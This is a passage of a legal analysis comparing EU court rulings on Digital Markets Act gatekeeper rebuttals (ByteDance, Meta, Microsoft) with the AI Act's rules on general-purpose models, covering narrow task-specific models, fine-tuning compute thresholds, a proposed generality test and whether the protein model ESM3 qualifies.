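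ByteDance's figures on "multi-homing", the use of several competing services in parallel, were more substantial. About 82% of TikTok's users also used Instagram and 77% also used Facebook. ByteDance took this as proof that TikTok did not lock anyone in. But in its own data, more than 65% of the users of every network it compared used two others as well. The court reasoned that if parallel use were enough for a rebuttal, almost no social network could be an important gateway, even though the DMA expressly covers social networks. ByteDance had also supplied nothing on how intensively people used each network, while the Commission had found that users, especially young ones, spent more time on TikTok than elsewhere.

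The reasoning on multi-homing would easily apply to AI. A developer might argue that its model invents facts or fails at long tasks, but those flaws do not distinguish it from the most advanced models if they have the same flaws.

The court also rejected ByteDance's remaining arguments. ByteDance described TikTok as a challenger to Meta and Alphabet, and the court agreed that this had been true in 2018. But it found that TikTok had since consolidated its position despite the launch of competing services such as Meta's Reels, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Bytedance's action dismissed by the CJEU*. ByteDance had also made "additional" arguments about the DMA's policy objectives. The Commission was right to disregard them because they did not relate to the thresholds, as the law firm Macfarlanes explains in *First DMA ruling EU court upholds ByteDance's gatekeeper designation*.

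### What the court requires of a rebuttal

ByteDance wanted the Commission to be obliged to investigate whenever a company raised doubts or offered prima facie evidence (enough to make a case at first sight). The General Court set a higher standard, requiring a company to establish "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are open to question. It inferred this from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly". But a company does not have to disprove the presumption conclusively, and the Commission may not expect it to take "excessive or unrealistic steps".

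The company bears the burden of proof. The DMA's preamble calls this "the burden of adducing evidence", a phrase the Commission later used in its AI Guidelines, but the court treated it as a full burden of proof. The softer wording of the Guidelines therefore probably won't help an AI provider much.

The court was more generous about the kinds of evidence that count. The preamble limits the Commission to elements that "directly relate to the quantitative criteria", and gives a list. The court held that the list is not exhaustive and that evidence need not be numerical, as long as it relates directly to one of the presumptions. Otherwise some presumptions would be impossible to rebut. For example, the only listed element for an entrenched position is the number of years the service has met the user thresholds, which is almost the same fact that triggers the presumption. The preamble excludes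 only economic arguments about market definition or efficiencies. By the same logic, an AI provider should be able to rely on evidence about architecture or training data as well as on compute and benchmark scores.

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, whose Grand Chamber heard the case on 12 May 2026, according to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe's top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026). On 15 October, Advocate General Biondi proposed that the Court dismiss the appeal. The judges had asked him to address only part of the case, and his opinion does not bind them. They have not yet ruled.

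Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, reports that Biondi keeps the standard of a high degree of plausibility and restates it as requiring arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". But Biondi calls the General Court's use of "exceptionally" in setting the standard "unfortunate". The AI Act contains "exceptionally" but not "manifestly", so if the Court agrees with Biondi, it will be harder to derive a high standard of proof from the Act's wording alone.

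Biondi also thinks that once a company meets the standard, the Commission cannot reject its arguments without a market investigation, even though the DMA provides that the Commission "may" open one.

### Rebuttals that succeeded

The Commission has accepted many other rebuttals. These are the main cases up to the end of 2024, with the three rejections that reached the courts in the ByteDance and Meta cases:

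| The Commission's decision | Services |
|---|---|
| Rejected without an investigation | TikTok, Messenger, Facebook Marketplace (September 2023) |
| Accepted without an investigation | Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung's web browser (September 2023); the advertising services of TikTok and X (May 2024) |
| Accepted after an investigation | Apple's iMessage, Microsoft's Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising (February 2024); X's social network (October 2024) |

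All five rebuttals that went to an investigation succeeded, so the decisive step was to persuade the Commission to open one.

To rebut the presumption for Bing and Edge, Microsoft produced data showing that Bing had 3.6% of search engine activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search, and that Edge had 5.8% of browser activity and was ten times smaller than Google Chrome. ByteDance cited the Bing and Edge cases in its own defence, but the General Court pointed out that TikTok was half the size of its largest rivals and that ByteDance had not given the Commission comparable data.

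In court, ByteDance presented a new calculation, under which TikTok had only 5–10% of the combined users of nine platforms. The judges refused to consider it because ByteDance had not presented it to the Commission. They added that some of the platforms, such as YouTube, were the wrong comparison because they were not social networks. An AI provider faces a similar choice of comparison group, and would be wise to present its choice to the Commission rather than wait for an appeal.

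Opera, a competing browser maker from Norway, has since challenged the Edge decision in court and lost. It argued that people with a new Windows computer have to go through Edge to download any other browser, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*. Designation would have given Windows users a screen offering a choice of browsers, according to PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case as court cites 5.8% browser usage* (2026).

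The General Court dismissed the challenge on 2 September 2026. According to *Digital Markets Act* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the Commission was entitled to rely on Edge's low usage and to compare it with other browsers. The Commission could also take into account that Edge runs on Blink, a browser engine that reduces Microsoft's control over key aspects of Edge. Edge's pre-installation on Windows did not outweigh this evidence. The case confirms that technical facts about a product, as well as user numbers, can support a rebuttal.

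### How Meta escaped for Marketplace

Meta contested the designation of two services connected to Facebook: Messenger, for messaging, and Marketplace, for classified advertising. The EU's General Court upheld the designation of Messenger in its *Judgment of the General Court* (2026), delivered on 3 June. Meta had argued that Messenger was merely Facebook's chat function, but Meta offered it as a separate mobile app, and most people used it that way. The Commission could also count people as Messenger users if they used Facebook too.

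Meta won its case over Marketplace without rebutting the presumption. On 31 July 2023, four weeks after its notification, it limited the number of items each user could list, which removed the criterion the Commission had used to identify business users. The Commission still relied on data from the previous three years to classify Marketplace as a service connecting businesses with consumers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Digital Markets Act* (2026), the General Court annulled the designation because the Commission should have considered the facts as they stood on the day of its decision and had not properly explained what the change meant.

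The nearest equivalent under the AI Act would be a developer who shows that its model is not general-purpose, so that the systemic-risk presumption never applies. The judgment should also help a provider that notified the Commission before training and has a finished model by the time the Commission decides. If that model is much narrower than planned, the Commission could not rely on the plan alone.

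It is less certain whether the provider could also use late test results to rebut the presumption itself. Schrepel reports that Biondi would require all rebuttal evidence under the DMA to come with the notification. Article 52(2) of the AI Act likewise refers to arguments presented "with its notification". But the General Court justified the DMA's strict procedure on the ground that the Commission must designate gatekeepers quickly, and Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision. A strict procedure also makes more sense for a platform that already has users to count than for a model that does not exist yet.

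Meta's victory came too late to have much practical effect. Meta had to comply with the DMA for Marketplace from March 2024. The Commission dropped the designation in April 2025, after further changes had left Marketplace with fewer than 10,000 business users, and the annulment came more than a year later. A Commission spokesperson called the annulment's impact "limited", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission expects "limited" impact following cancellation of Meta's designation as gatekeeper* (2026).

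### How far the analogy holds

Because the two laws share so much wording, a court interpreting Article 52 would probably look at the DMA cases, but it would not have to follow them. ByteDance relied on competition and State aid judgments that let companies present new evidence in court, and the General Court refused to apply them because the DMA has its own strict rules on rebuttal. An AI provider could similarly argue that the DMA's standard of proof should not apply to Article 52. That standard is also new. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments for "high degree of plausibility" and found the phrase only in the ByteDance judgment.

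The evidence also differs. Microsoft won largely with usage figures, which the Commission can check against company records and independent measurements. ByteDance put Bing's share at 10% of desktop searches and Microsoft's data put it at 3.6% of all search activity, but both figures could be correct because they measured different things. Capability and generality have no standard unit, and the Commission would have to infer them from benchmarks that the provider chose and ran.

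A provider could try to copy Microsoft's argument using compute. A model trained with 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the AI Act's threshold by the same factor as TikTok exceeded its threshold for end users. But it used only about a sixteenth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for Grok-3, which makes it look more like Edge than TikTok. The provider would still need test results, because a small share of the leading model's compute is only indirect evidence of weaker capabilities, whereas a browser's small share of usage is direct evidence that it is not an important gateway.

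The most important difference is probably that the AI Act procedure has no investigation stage. Under the DMA, arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question lead to an investigation, and the Commission decides afterwards. The AI Guidelines use the same phrase for a procedure without that stage. If the Commission treats the phrase as the whole test, it should accept arguments that would only have opened an investigation under the DMA. If it also requires full proof, it may reject a promising case that would have had several more months under the DMA. The second reading fits the AI Act's word "demonstrate" better, but it disadvantages providers whose evidence is good but incomplete.

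Article 52 does not prevent the Commission from asking questions and taking its time, which could amount to an informal investigation. But the provider would be worse off than Microsoft was, because the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk apply throughout the dispute. Bing and Edge had no gatekeeper duties while the Commission investigated them, and even a designated gatekeeper has six months to comply.

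A platform that loses its case can also fall below the thresholds later by shrinking or, as Meta did, by redesigning its service. An AI model's cumulative training compute never goes down, so its provider cannot do the same.

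## When does a model trained for one task fall outside the definition?

A model that can do only one kind of work may not be general-purpose, however much compute its developer used. If it isn't, Chapter V does not apply to it. The Commission accepts this for several kinds of model, and its examples are the best guide to how it would treat others.

### The Commission's examples

In the Guidelines section "When is a model a general-purpose AI model?", the European Commission discusses eight kinds of model trained for a specific task with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the compute threshold in the indicative criterion.

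| Task the developer trained the model for | Indicative criterion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | Met | It generates text |
| Generating speech from text | Met | It generates speech |
| Increasing the resolution of images | Met | It generates images |
| Filling in damaged or missing parts of images (inpainting) | Met | It generates images |
| Generating music from text prompts that include lyrics | Met | Sung lyrics count as speech |
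| Generating sound effects | Met | It can generate speech, though badly |
| Playing chess or video games | Not met | It generates no language, and no images or video from text |
| Modelling weather or physical systems | Not met | It generates no language, and no images or video from text |

The Commission would place all eight models outside the definition, provided that each "can only competently perform a narrow set of tasks". The transcription model meets the criterion because of its compute and its output, so the Commission starts by presuming that it is general-purpose. That presumption is rebutted if the model can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. For the chess and weather models, the criterion already suggests that they are not general-purpose, and the narrowness of their tasks confirms it.

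By contrast, the Commission considers a model "likely" to be general-purpose if its developer used the same 10^24 FLOP to train it on a broad range of text from the internet. The law firm Bird & Bird concludes in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* that the ability to perform a wide range of tasks remains the decisive test.

The Commission's exemption covers a transcription model only if the model can do nothing competently beyond a narrow set of tasks, so many products sold for transcription may not qualify. For example, a developer can build a good transcriber by adding audio input to an existing language model, and the result may also be able to summarise the recording, translate it and answer questions about it. Such a model doesn't meet the condition, even if customers only use it to transcribe.

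Under the April 2025 draft, a developer could rebut the presumption it proposed by pointing to the model's modality or to specific characteristics of its training data, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran in *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The final text instead bases the decision on what the model can do. Training a model only on recordings and transcripts is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that it is narrow.

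The sound-effects model can produce speech, but only poorly, which the Commission illustrates with content that is not consistent over a brief conversation. This is the only example that indicates how badly a model must perform a task before the ability stops counting under the definition. It suggests that a developer need not prove that its model is incapable of other tasks, only that it performs them poorly.

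The examples also show that the Commission groups tasks into rather broad categories, which favours developers of specialised models. It treats playing video games as a narrow set of tasks, although one game may have little in common with the next. It would presumably treat transcribing speech in fifty languages the same way.

The Commission's treatment of images and music is harder to reconcile. It counts image generators as potentially general-purpose because they can produce such varied pictures from text. Music generators also produce varied content from text, and recital 99 lists audio alongside images and video as a form of flexible output, yet the Commission is ready to call music a narrow task. Perhaps this is because people use pictures for more purposes, from advertising to engineering diagrams, but the Commission does not give that reason. The developer of an image generator could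 fairly ask for its model to be treated as narrow too.

The upscaling and inpainting models may not meet the criterion, because it covers models that generate images from text, whereas an upscaler turns one image into another. The Commission reaches the same result either way, so this possible error matters little for these two models. But a developer whose model takes only images as input has an extra argument that it is not general-purpose.

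Models whose tasks all lie within one science are harder to classify. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that one such model, designed for protein design and trained with the same 10^24 FLOP, is general-purpose.

### Purpose and capability

Suppose a company trains a language model on a broad range of text and sells it only to law firms for drafting contracts. The licence forbids any other use, and a filter blocks questions unrelated to law. The model is still general-purpose, because the definition in Article 3(63) depends on what a model is "capable of", and without the filter this one can write code, translate novels and explain chemistry.

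The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers that predates the Guidelines, also states that a model can have significant generality even if its developer built or fine-tuned it to be particularly good at one task, or at several tasks in one domain. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of data.) The Commission uses the phrase "trained specifically for" in each of its examples of narrow models, but such training therefore can't by itself put a model outside the definition.

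The Act's duties for an AI system depend on the context of use, but the European Commission explains that the rules on general-purpose models apply to the model itself, whatever its ultimate use. Companies that know the rules on systems could easily miss this difference. The rules on high-risk systems refer to an "intended purpose", but *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) points out that general-purpose models do not have one.

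A developer that trained a model from scratch only on statutes, contracts and judgments would have a better claim that its model falls outside the definition, though the claim still looks weak. Contracts and judgments cover subjects from medicine to shipping, and a model that learned to draft them well would probably also have learned to summarise, explain and reason in general.

A technical lock might work better than a licence. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, mention that a developer could use cryptographic verification to make a capable model run only inside a particular device, such as a robot. The developer could then argue that the model falls outside the definition because nobody can integrate it "into a variety of downstream systems". But the developer holds the key and can build the model into another product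 whenever it likes, which weakens the argument.

### A provider's own specialised version

Under the Commission's Guidelines, a provider that trains a general model and fine-tunes a copy for contract drafting cannot present the copy as a separate, narrow model. In the section on the model lifecycle, the Commission considers the lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives a model its general abilities. Anything the same provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, counts as further development of the same model.

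The specialised version therefore has the same status as the general model, and the provider has to keep the documentation up to date for both. The general model's compute also counts towards the specialised version's total, so the provider can't claim to be below 10^23 FLOP by counting only the small amount it used for fine-tuning.

The rule is less clear when further training has destroyed a model's other abilities and the provider releases only the specialised version. Under the lifecycle rule, that version is still the same model that came out of pre-training, but this does not settle whether it is still general. Article 3(63) is in the present tense and excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, which suggests judging the model as it is on release. On that reading, the model could be narrow even though it was once general.

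Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that a modification can narrow a model enough to put its general-purpose status in question, but they don't specify when this happens. Ordinary fine-tuning seems unlikely to be enough, since a model fine-tuned on contracts can usually still write an email. Two other techniques they list have more potential to narrow a model this far. Unlearning removes information from a model, and pruning removes parts of the model itself. A provider relying on either would need to show that the model has actually lost abilities and that a little further training would not restore them.

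### When another company specialises the model

If another company modifies the model, the European Commission treats that company as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the company used more than a third of the original model's training compute to modify it.

Take an original model with 20 billion parameters and 8.3 trillion training tokens:

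6 × (2 × 10^10) × (8.3 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP

A third of that is about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Now suppose a legal software company fine-tunes the model on one billion tokens of contracts:

6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP

The company's training is below the threshold by a factor of about 2,800. To cross it, the company would have to train the model on about 2.8 trillion tokens, a third as many as the original developer used. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present.

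If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. For the model in the example, the threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of what it would be with the actual figure, so it is worth asking the original developer for that figure.

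It may also be unclear who is modifying the model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface without giving them the parameters. The Commission suggests that control over the parameters may be an important factor in such cases, which would favour treating the original developer as the modifier.

A company that modifies a model enough to count as a provider has lighter duties than the original provider, because its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content need to cover only the modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one has high-impact capabilities too, and the company must notify the Commission.

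Most companies that adapt someone else's model therefore don't need to argue that their version has a narrow purpose. The legal software company, for example, has no duties under Chapter V whether or not its version is narrow. The argument matters mainly to developers that train their own models from scratch.

If a company used 5 × 10^23 FLOP to turn the example model into one that could only transcribe, it would cross the one-third threshold, and the loss of generality would certainly be a significant change. Yet the result would not be a general-purpose model, so the company would not become the provider of one. The Guidelines do not address this case, but the Act's definition should prevail over a compute criterion.

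### A decision without a filing

A developer that considers its model too narrow for the definition makes that decision itself, without applying for an exemption or filing anything.

This also holds above 10^25 FLOP, because the systemic-risk presumption covers only general-purpose models. A company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that can only transcribe would not have to submit a notification.

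The provider bears the burden of proof under Article 52, but the Commission would probably bear it here. To fine the transcription company, the Commission would presumably have to establish that the model meets the definition. The company would still be unwise to rely on that and keep no evidence of its own.

The drawback is that the company never gets a decision it can rely on. If it wrongly concludes that its model falls outside the definition, it has been in breach since it released the model, and if training used more than 10^25 FLOP, it has also failed to notify. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Small developers therefore face a maximum of €15 million, because 3% of a €20 million turnover, for example, would be only €600,000.

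In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper tells companies to assess their own models closely. Another firm, Quinn Emanuel, warns in *Obligations on General-Purpose AI Model Providers* that the criterion may catch specialised products whose developers never thought of them as general-purpose, and predicts litigation over how general a model has to be. A sensible developer would record the data it used, the inputs its model accepts and the model's performance on tasks outside its speciality. The Commission may find such a record hard to check, but a developer without one would have little evidence to offer if the Commission asked.

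### A term without a definition

The developer's assessment depends on "significant generality", which the Guidelines also leave undefined, as DLA Piper points out. The examples cover the clear cases but do not establish whether a model that transcribes, translates and summarises performs a wide range of tasks.

The boundary is hard to draw partly because the concept comes from legislation. Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* argues that "general-purpose AI" is a legal construct and that researchers spoke of "foundation models" instead. Researchers therefore had little reason to work out where general-purpose status begins. Other lawmakers have not settled the question either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found only eight definitions of general-purpose AI in the laws and policies it covered, against 27 of generative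 AI, and concluded that such rules have "little definitional foundation to stand on".

The Commission can reasonably reply that a fixed list of tasks would soon be out of date and easy to design around, but this does not rule out a test of generality. According to Mason Hayes & Curran, the AI Office thought in April 2025 that benchmarks were "too immature" for such a test. The most developed proposal since then is the framework by Burden and colleagues, another of the outside studies for the JRC.

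### How the proposed test works

Counting tasks leads nowhere, because anyone can split one task into ten or merge ten into one. Burden and colleagues therefore test the abilities that tasks require. They start from a list of 14 that draws on research into human intelligence, and select the four they consider most relevant:

- attention and search, or finding the relevant items in a mass of information
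- comprehension and expression, or understanding meaning and putting ideas into words or another form
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, or generalising from examples and instructions
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They leave out abilities such as physical movement because a model can do a great deal of intellectual work without them. They admit that a different selection could be defensible.

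Before testing, the evaluator decides exactly what to test, including any tools the model may use, such as web search. The evaluator then excludes models that can't take instructions for flexible tasks. The instructions may be spoken or consist of a few worked examples, so a model is not excluded just because it can't read text.

The remaining models take a test called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) assembled it from 16,108 questions in existing benchmarks, as described in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. *Nature* published the work in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*. A language model follows written scoring guides to rate how much each question demands of each ability, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. The researchers checked that these ratings agreed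 with human ratings. A logic puzzle about overlapping groups might get a 4 for logical reasoning and a 0 for understanding other people's minds.

The ratings show where a model starts to fail. For each ability, the evaluator works out the share of correct answers at each level of demand, ignoring questions that demand more of some other ability. Otherwise, a model that failed a simple sum because the question was hard to read would be marked down for arithmetic. The model's score is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. If it answers 60% correctly at level 4 and 35% at level 5, its score is about 4.4.

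This gives more information than an average benchmark score, which depends on how many hard questions the benchmark contains. The ratings are also good predictors of which questions a model will answer correctly. Given one question it will get right and one it will get wrong, a predictor based on the ratings typically gives the first a higher chance of success at least 85% of the time.

The last step is to choose how to combine the scores. Suppose a model scores 6 on two abilities and 2 on the other two. Its arithmetic mean is 4.0. The geometric mean, which penalises weak areas more, is 3.5, and the harmonic mean, which is stricter still, is 3.0. The evaluator could instead set a pass mark for each ability and require the model to pass three out of four. With a pass mark of 4.0, this model would be general-purpose only under the arithmetic mean.

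### What it found

Burden and colleagues applied the method to 15 language models. These are ten of the results, using the ordinary average:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.61 |
| Davinci-002 | 0.90 |
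| Babbage-002 | 0.57 |

The choice of average made little difference, because nearly every model was about equally good at everything. The threshold mattered far more. Eight of the 15 models would count as general-purpose at a threshold of 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5.

The researchers do not prescribe a threshold, but they describe 4.0 as a level that fits people's intuitions about which models are general-purpose. They give GPT-4o as an example of a model that qualifies, although their table puts it just below 4.0. Llama 3.1 405B would not count as general-purpose either, even though Epoch AI estimates its compute at nearly four times the systemic-risk threshold, above which the Act presumes a model to be among the most advanced in the world.

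The lower scores are equally problematic. Llama 3.2 1B has about a billion parameters, the size that recital 98 associates with significant generality, but it scores only slightly more than half of the lowest threshold the researchers discuss in detail. GPT-3.5 Turbo could write essays, translate and program, but it also scores well below that threshold. Both models were less capable than their successors, but it is hard to see how they were less general.

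The method seems to measure mainly the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, and much less their variety. The Act requires both breadth and competence, so difficulty is relevant, but "competently" is an undemanding standard. The researchers suggest eventually tying the levels to human performance, so that only one person in 10,000 could solve a task at level 4. If the levels turned out to match that scale, a threshold of 4.0 would exclude models as competent as almost any human.

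They also recommend revising the threshold as models improve. That makes sense for high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. But the definition in Article 3(63) contains no such comparison, and a model that could do a wide range of tasks in 2025 can still do them when better models exist.

### Narrow models under the test

All 15 models in the study were language models with broad abilities, so it provides no results for the kind of model whose status is most likely to be disputed. Its procedure does suggest what would happen to some models of that kind.

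Burden and colleagues would exclude a model that only transcribes speech, without any benchmark testing, because it can't take instructions for other tasks. If a user says "translate this into German", the model just transcribes those words. They would exclude the upscaler and the chess model for the same reason. This criterion agrees with the Commission's examples and is easy to check, so it is probably the most useful part of the framework for a developer.

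A transcriber built on a language model might well follow the instruction and produce the German. It would then not be screened out and would take the full test, where its scores would reflect its other abilities. The same check therefore separates two products that customers may be unable to tell apart.

Music and image generators are harder to classify. A music model takes instructions, but only about music, and it is not obvious whether those count as flexible tasks. If the evaluator decided that they did, the model would have to demonstrate logical reasoning through music, and would presumably do badly. An image generator might fail for a similar reason, although the Commission regards such models as potentially general because they can produce a wide variety of pictures. The framework has no separate way to credit that variety.

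The scores could also help with models specialised after training. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing a model's scores before and after the change and adding up the differences. Suppose a general model scores 4 on all four abilities. After fine-tuning with less than a thousandth of the original compute, it scores 3 on comprehension and expression and 1 on each of the other three. The total difference is 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10, so this is plainly a different model, but the one-third rule would miss the change. The researchers do not say how large the difference must be, because they regard that as a decision for policymakers.

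## Is a model general-purpose if all its tasks lie within one science?

The AI Act leaves open whether a "wide range of distinct tasks" must extend beyond one field. The question matters most in biology, where some models can do many different tasks, but only with proteins or DNA. A good test case is ESM3, a protein model that the US company EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024.

### What ESM3 does

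Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. The model ESM3 works with a protein's amino acid sequence, structure and function. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, turned all three into tokens, hid a random share of the tokens and trained the model to predict the hidden ones. A user enters whatever is known or wanted about a protein, and the model fills in the rest.

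The developers used ESM3 to design a new green fluorescent protein, a relative of the protein that makes some jellyfish glow. Only 58% of its sequence matches the closest known fluorescent protein. According to EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*, they found it by testing two batches of 96 candidates in the laboratory, and it is about as bright as natural green fluorescent proteins.

The model comes in three sizes. Hayes and colleagues list four training runs, two of them for the smallest size:

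| Parameters | Tokens processed in training | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | About 80 billion | 6.72 × 10^20 |
| 1.4 billion | About 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 |
| 7.7 billion | About 550 billion | 2.47 × 10^22 |
| 98.5 billion | About 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 |

Anyone can download an open version of ESM3 with 1.4 billion parameters. The two larger models are available only through an online interface with safety filters, according to Qureshi and colleagues in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. They want the Act's rules on systemic risk to cover ESM3, but conclude that the rules probably don't cover it at present.

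### Five tasks or one?

Much of the definition in Article 3(63) fits ESM3 easily. The model was trained to predict hidden tokens, which is a form of self-supervision. Qureshi and colleagues consider it clear that other developers can integrate ESM3 into a variety of products, and the use of earlier ESM models supports this view. EvolutionaryScale reports that other groups used those models to flag dangerous COVID variants, predict the clinical effects of mutations and improve antibodies, in some cases after fine-tuning.

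Whether ESM3 performs "distinct tasks" is more debatable. Qureshi and colleagues list five candidates: generating new sequences, predicting structure, finding a sequence that folds into a given structure, labelling a protein's function, and designing a protein step by step. It makes more sense to count tasks by what the user gets, and a predicted structure is useful for different things than a new enzyme. A sceptic could instead count all five as one task, completing the description of a protein. But a chatbot would then also have only one task, predicting the next token, and nobody concludes that it is narrow.

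The largest version also does at least some of this competently. On a standard test of structure prediction, where 1 is a perfect score, it scored 0.895, compared with 0.865 for the earlier model ESMFold.

The remaining requirement is "significant generality". On a broad reading, a model can meet it within one domain, because the definition refers to distinct tasks, not distinct fields. Recital 98 slightly supports this reading for ESM3, because it treats having at least a billion parameters as a sign of generality, and every version of ESM3 has more than that.

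On the opposite reading, a model that is broad within one field is still narrow. Most people would not call a model general-purpose if it could do everything with proteins but couldn't write a letter or add up a bill. The text, audio, images and video mentioned in recital 99 can be about almost anything. Even people who worry about biological models tend to describe them as narrow. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, call them "narrow but highly capable", although they were not interpreting the AI Act.

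The broad reading also needs a limit. A weather model that forecasts rain, wind and storm tracks performs several tasks within one science, yet the Commission gives weather modelling as an example of a narrow set of tasks. Its example extends to models of "physical systems", which Qureshi and colleagues think closely matches ESM3. But the example doesn't settle the matter, because it applies only if the model's tasks are narrow, which is the point in dispute.

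The narrow reading seems to fit the Commission's examples and the ordinary meaning of "general-purpose" better. But the wording of Article 3(63) is compatible with both readings, and the Court of Justice could adopt the broad one.

### Is a protein sequence language?

ESM3 does not generate images or video, so it can meet the Commission's indicative criterion only if protein sequences count as language. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, argues that they do, so the largest ESM3 model already meets the criterion. ESM3 generates sequences in which different combinations of amino acids have different meanings, much like words in a sentence, and the criterion is not expressly limited to human language.

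Qureshi and colleagues read the Guidelines the other way. The European Commission says it chose language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which suggests that the Commission meant human language. Hopkins replies that ESM3 does all three things with proteins, but this stretches "communicate" a good deal, since a protein sequence can't express a legal argument or a recipe.

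Two details slightly support Hopkins. The Commission counts computer code as text, so "language" includes more than the languages people speak. Qureshi and colleagues also overstate their case when they write that ESM3 receives no human-language input at any stage, because users can prompt it with keywords for a protein's function, and it can predict such keywords. Still, choosing labels from a fixed biological vocabulary is very different from generating language in the Commission's sense.

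Hopkins also relies on the Commission's exception for models that do not meet the criterion but "exceptionally" have significant generality. Whether biological models fit that exception depends on the same dispute over breadth within one field. Hopkins adds that even narrow biological models should qualify because they combine well, since one model's output can serve as another's input. By that reasoning, a transcription model would also qualify because it combines well with a chatbot, yet the Commission regards it as narrow.

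### The compute figure belongs to the largest version

Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the version with 1.4 billion parameters, and conclude that even the smallest ESM3 exceeds the compute threshold tenfold. The standard formula, with the 771 billion tokens they cite, gives a much lower figure:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

Even this is probably too high, because 771 billion is the number of unique tokens in the largest model's training data. For the largest model, the parameters and tokens in the original paper give almost exactly the published figure:

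6 × (9.85 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^12) ≈ 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP

Hayes and colleagues also specify that the figure is for ESM3 "at its largest scale". The longer of their two training runs with 1.4 billion parameters used about 1/37 of the 10^23 FLOP threshold. A model of that size would have to process about 12 trillion tokens during training to reach the threshold.

The error matters because Qureshi and colleagues base their case on the open version, which anyone can copy and run. That version fails both parts of the indicative criterion, so it would still fail even if the Commission accepted protein sequences as language. Only the largest version would then meet the criterion, and its users must already use a filtered interface.

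The argument from the Act itself still holds for the open version, since Article 3(63) does not mention compute and this version has more than a billion parameters. But the argument is weaker than it is for the largest version. Hayes and colleagues found that larger models were better at the hardest design problems. They also trained the open version without a large collection of antibody sequences, filtered out data on viruses and listed toxins, and removed its ability to follow prompts about either. It may therefore be competent at fewer tasks.

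The Act's research exemption is another obstacle. According to Hopkins, it covers only models developed solely for scientific research, which excludes the largest ESM3 because it is on the market. The case for exempting the open version is stronger because it was released for academic researchers, though the fact that a commercial company developed it counts against exemption.

If "language" means human language, no version of ESM3 meets the criterion, so the provider has no presumption to rebut and the Commission would have to show that the model is general-purpose.

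### What the Act says about biology

Classifying a model as general-purpose would do little by itself to reduce biological risk, because the duties to assess and mitigate dangers apply only to models with systemic risk. The largest ESM3 model used about a ninth of the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so those duties would apply only if the Commission designated it as a model with systemic risk.

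The designation criteria in Annex XIII (point (d), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu) cover a model's types of input and output, the state of the art for each type, and "the specific type of inputs and outputs (e.g. biological sequences)". Recital 110 names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including lower barriers to developing weapons. Qureshi and colleagues infer that the legislature had more than chatbots in mind and argue that the Commission's focus on human language defeats this intention.

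Annex XIII is the better evidence, because the legislature would have had little reason to mention biological sequences if no model that works with them could be general-purpose. But the mention could also be explained by general language models, which can learn to read and write DNA or protein sequences too. The Commission might well want to consider that ability when deciding whether to designate such a model.

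Recital 110 is weaker support, because general language models also raise biological concerns. Hopkins distinguishes the concern that chatbots could enable more people to attempt an attack from the concern that specialised models could make an attack more harmful. The recital's phrase about barriers to entry fits the first concern at least as well as the second.

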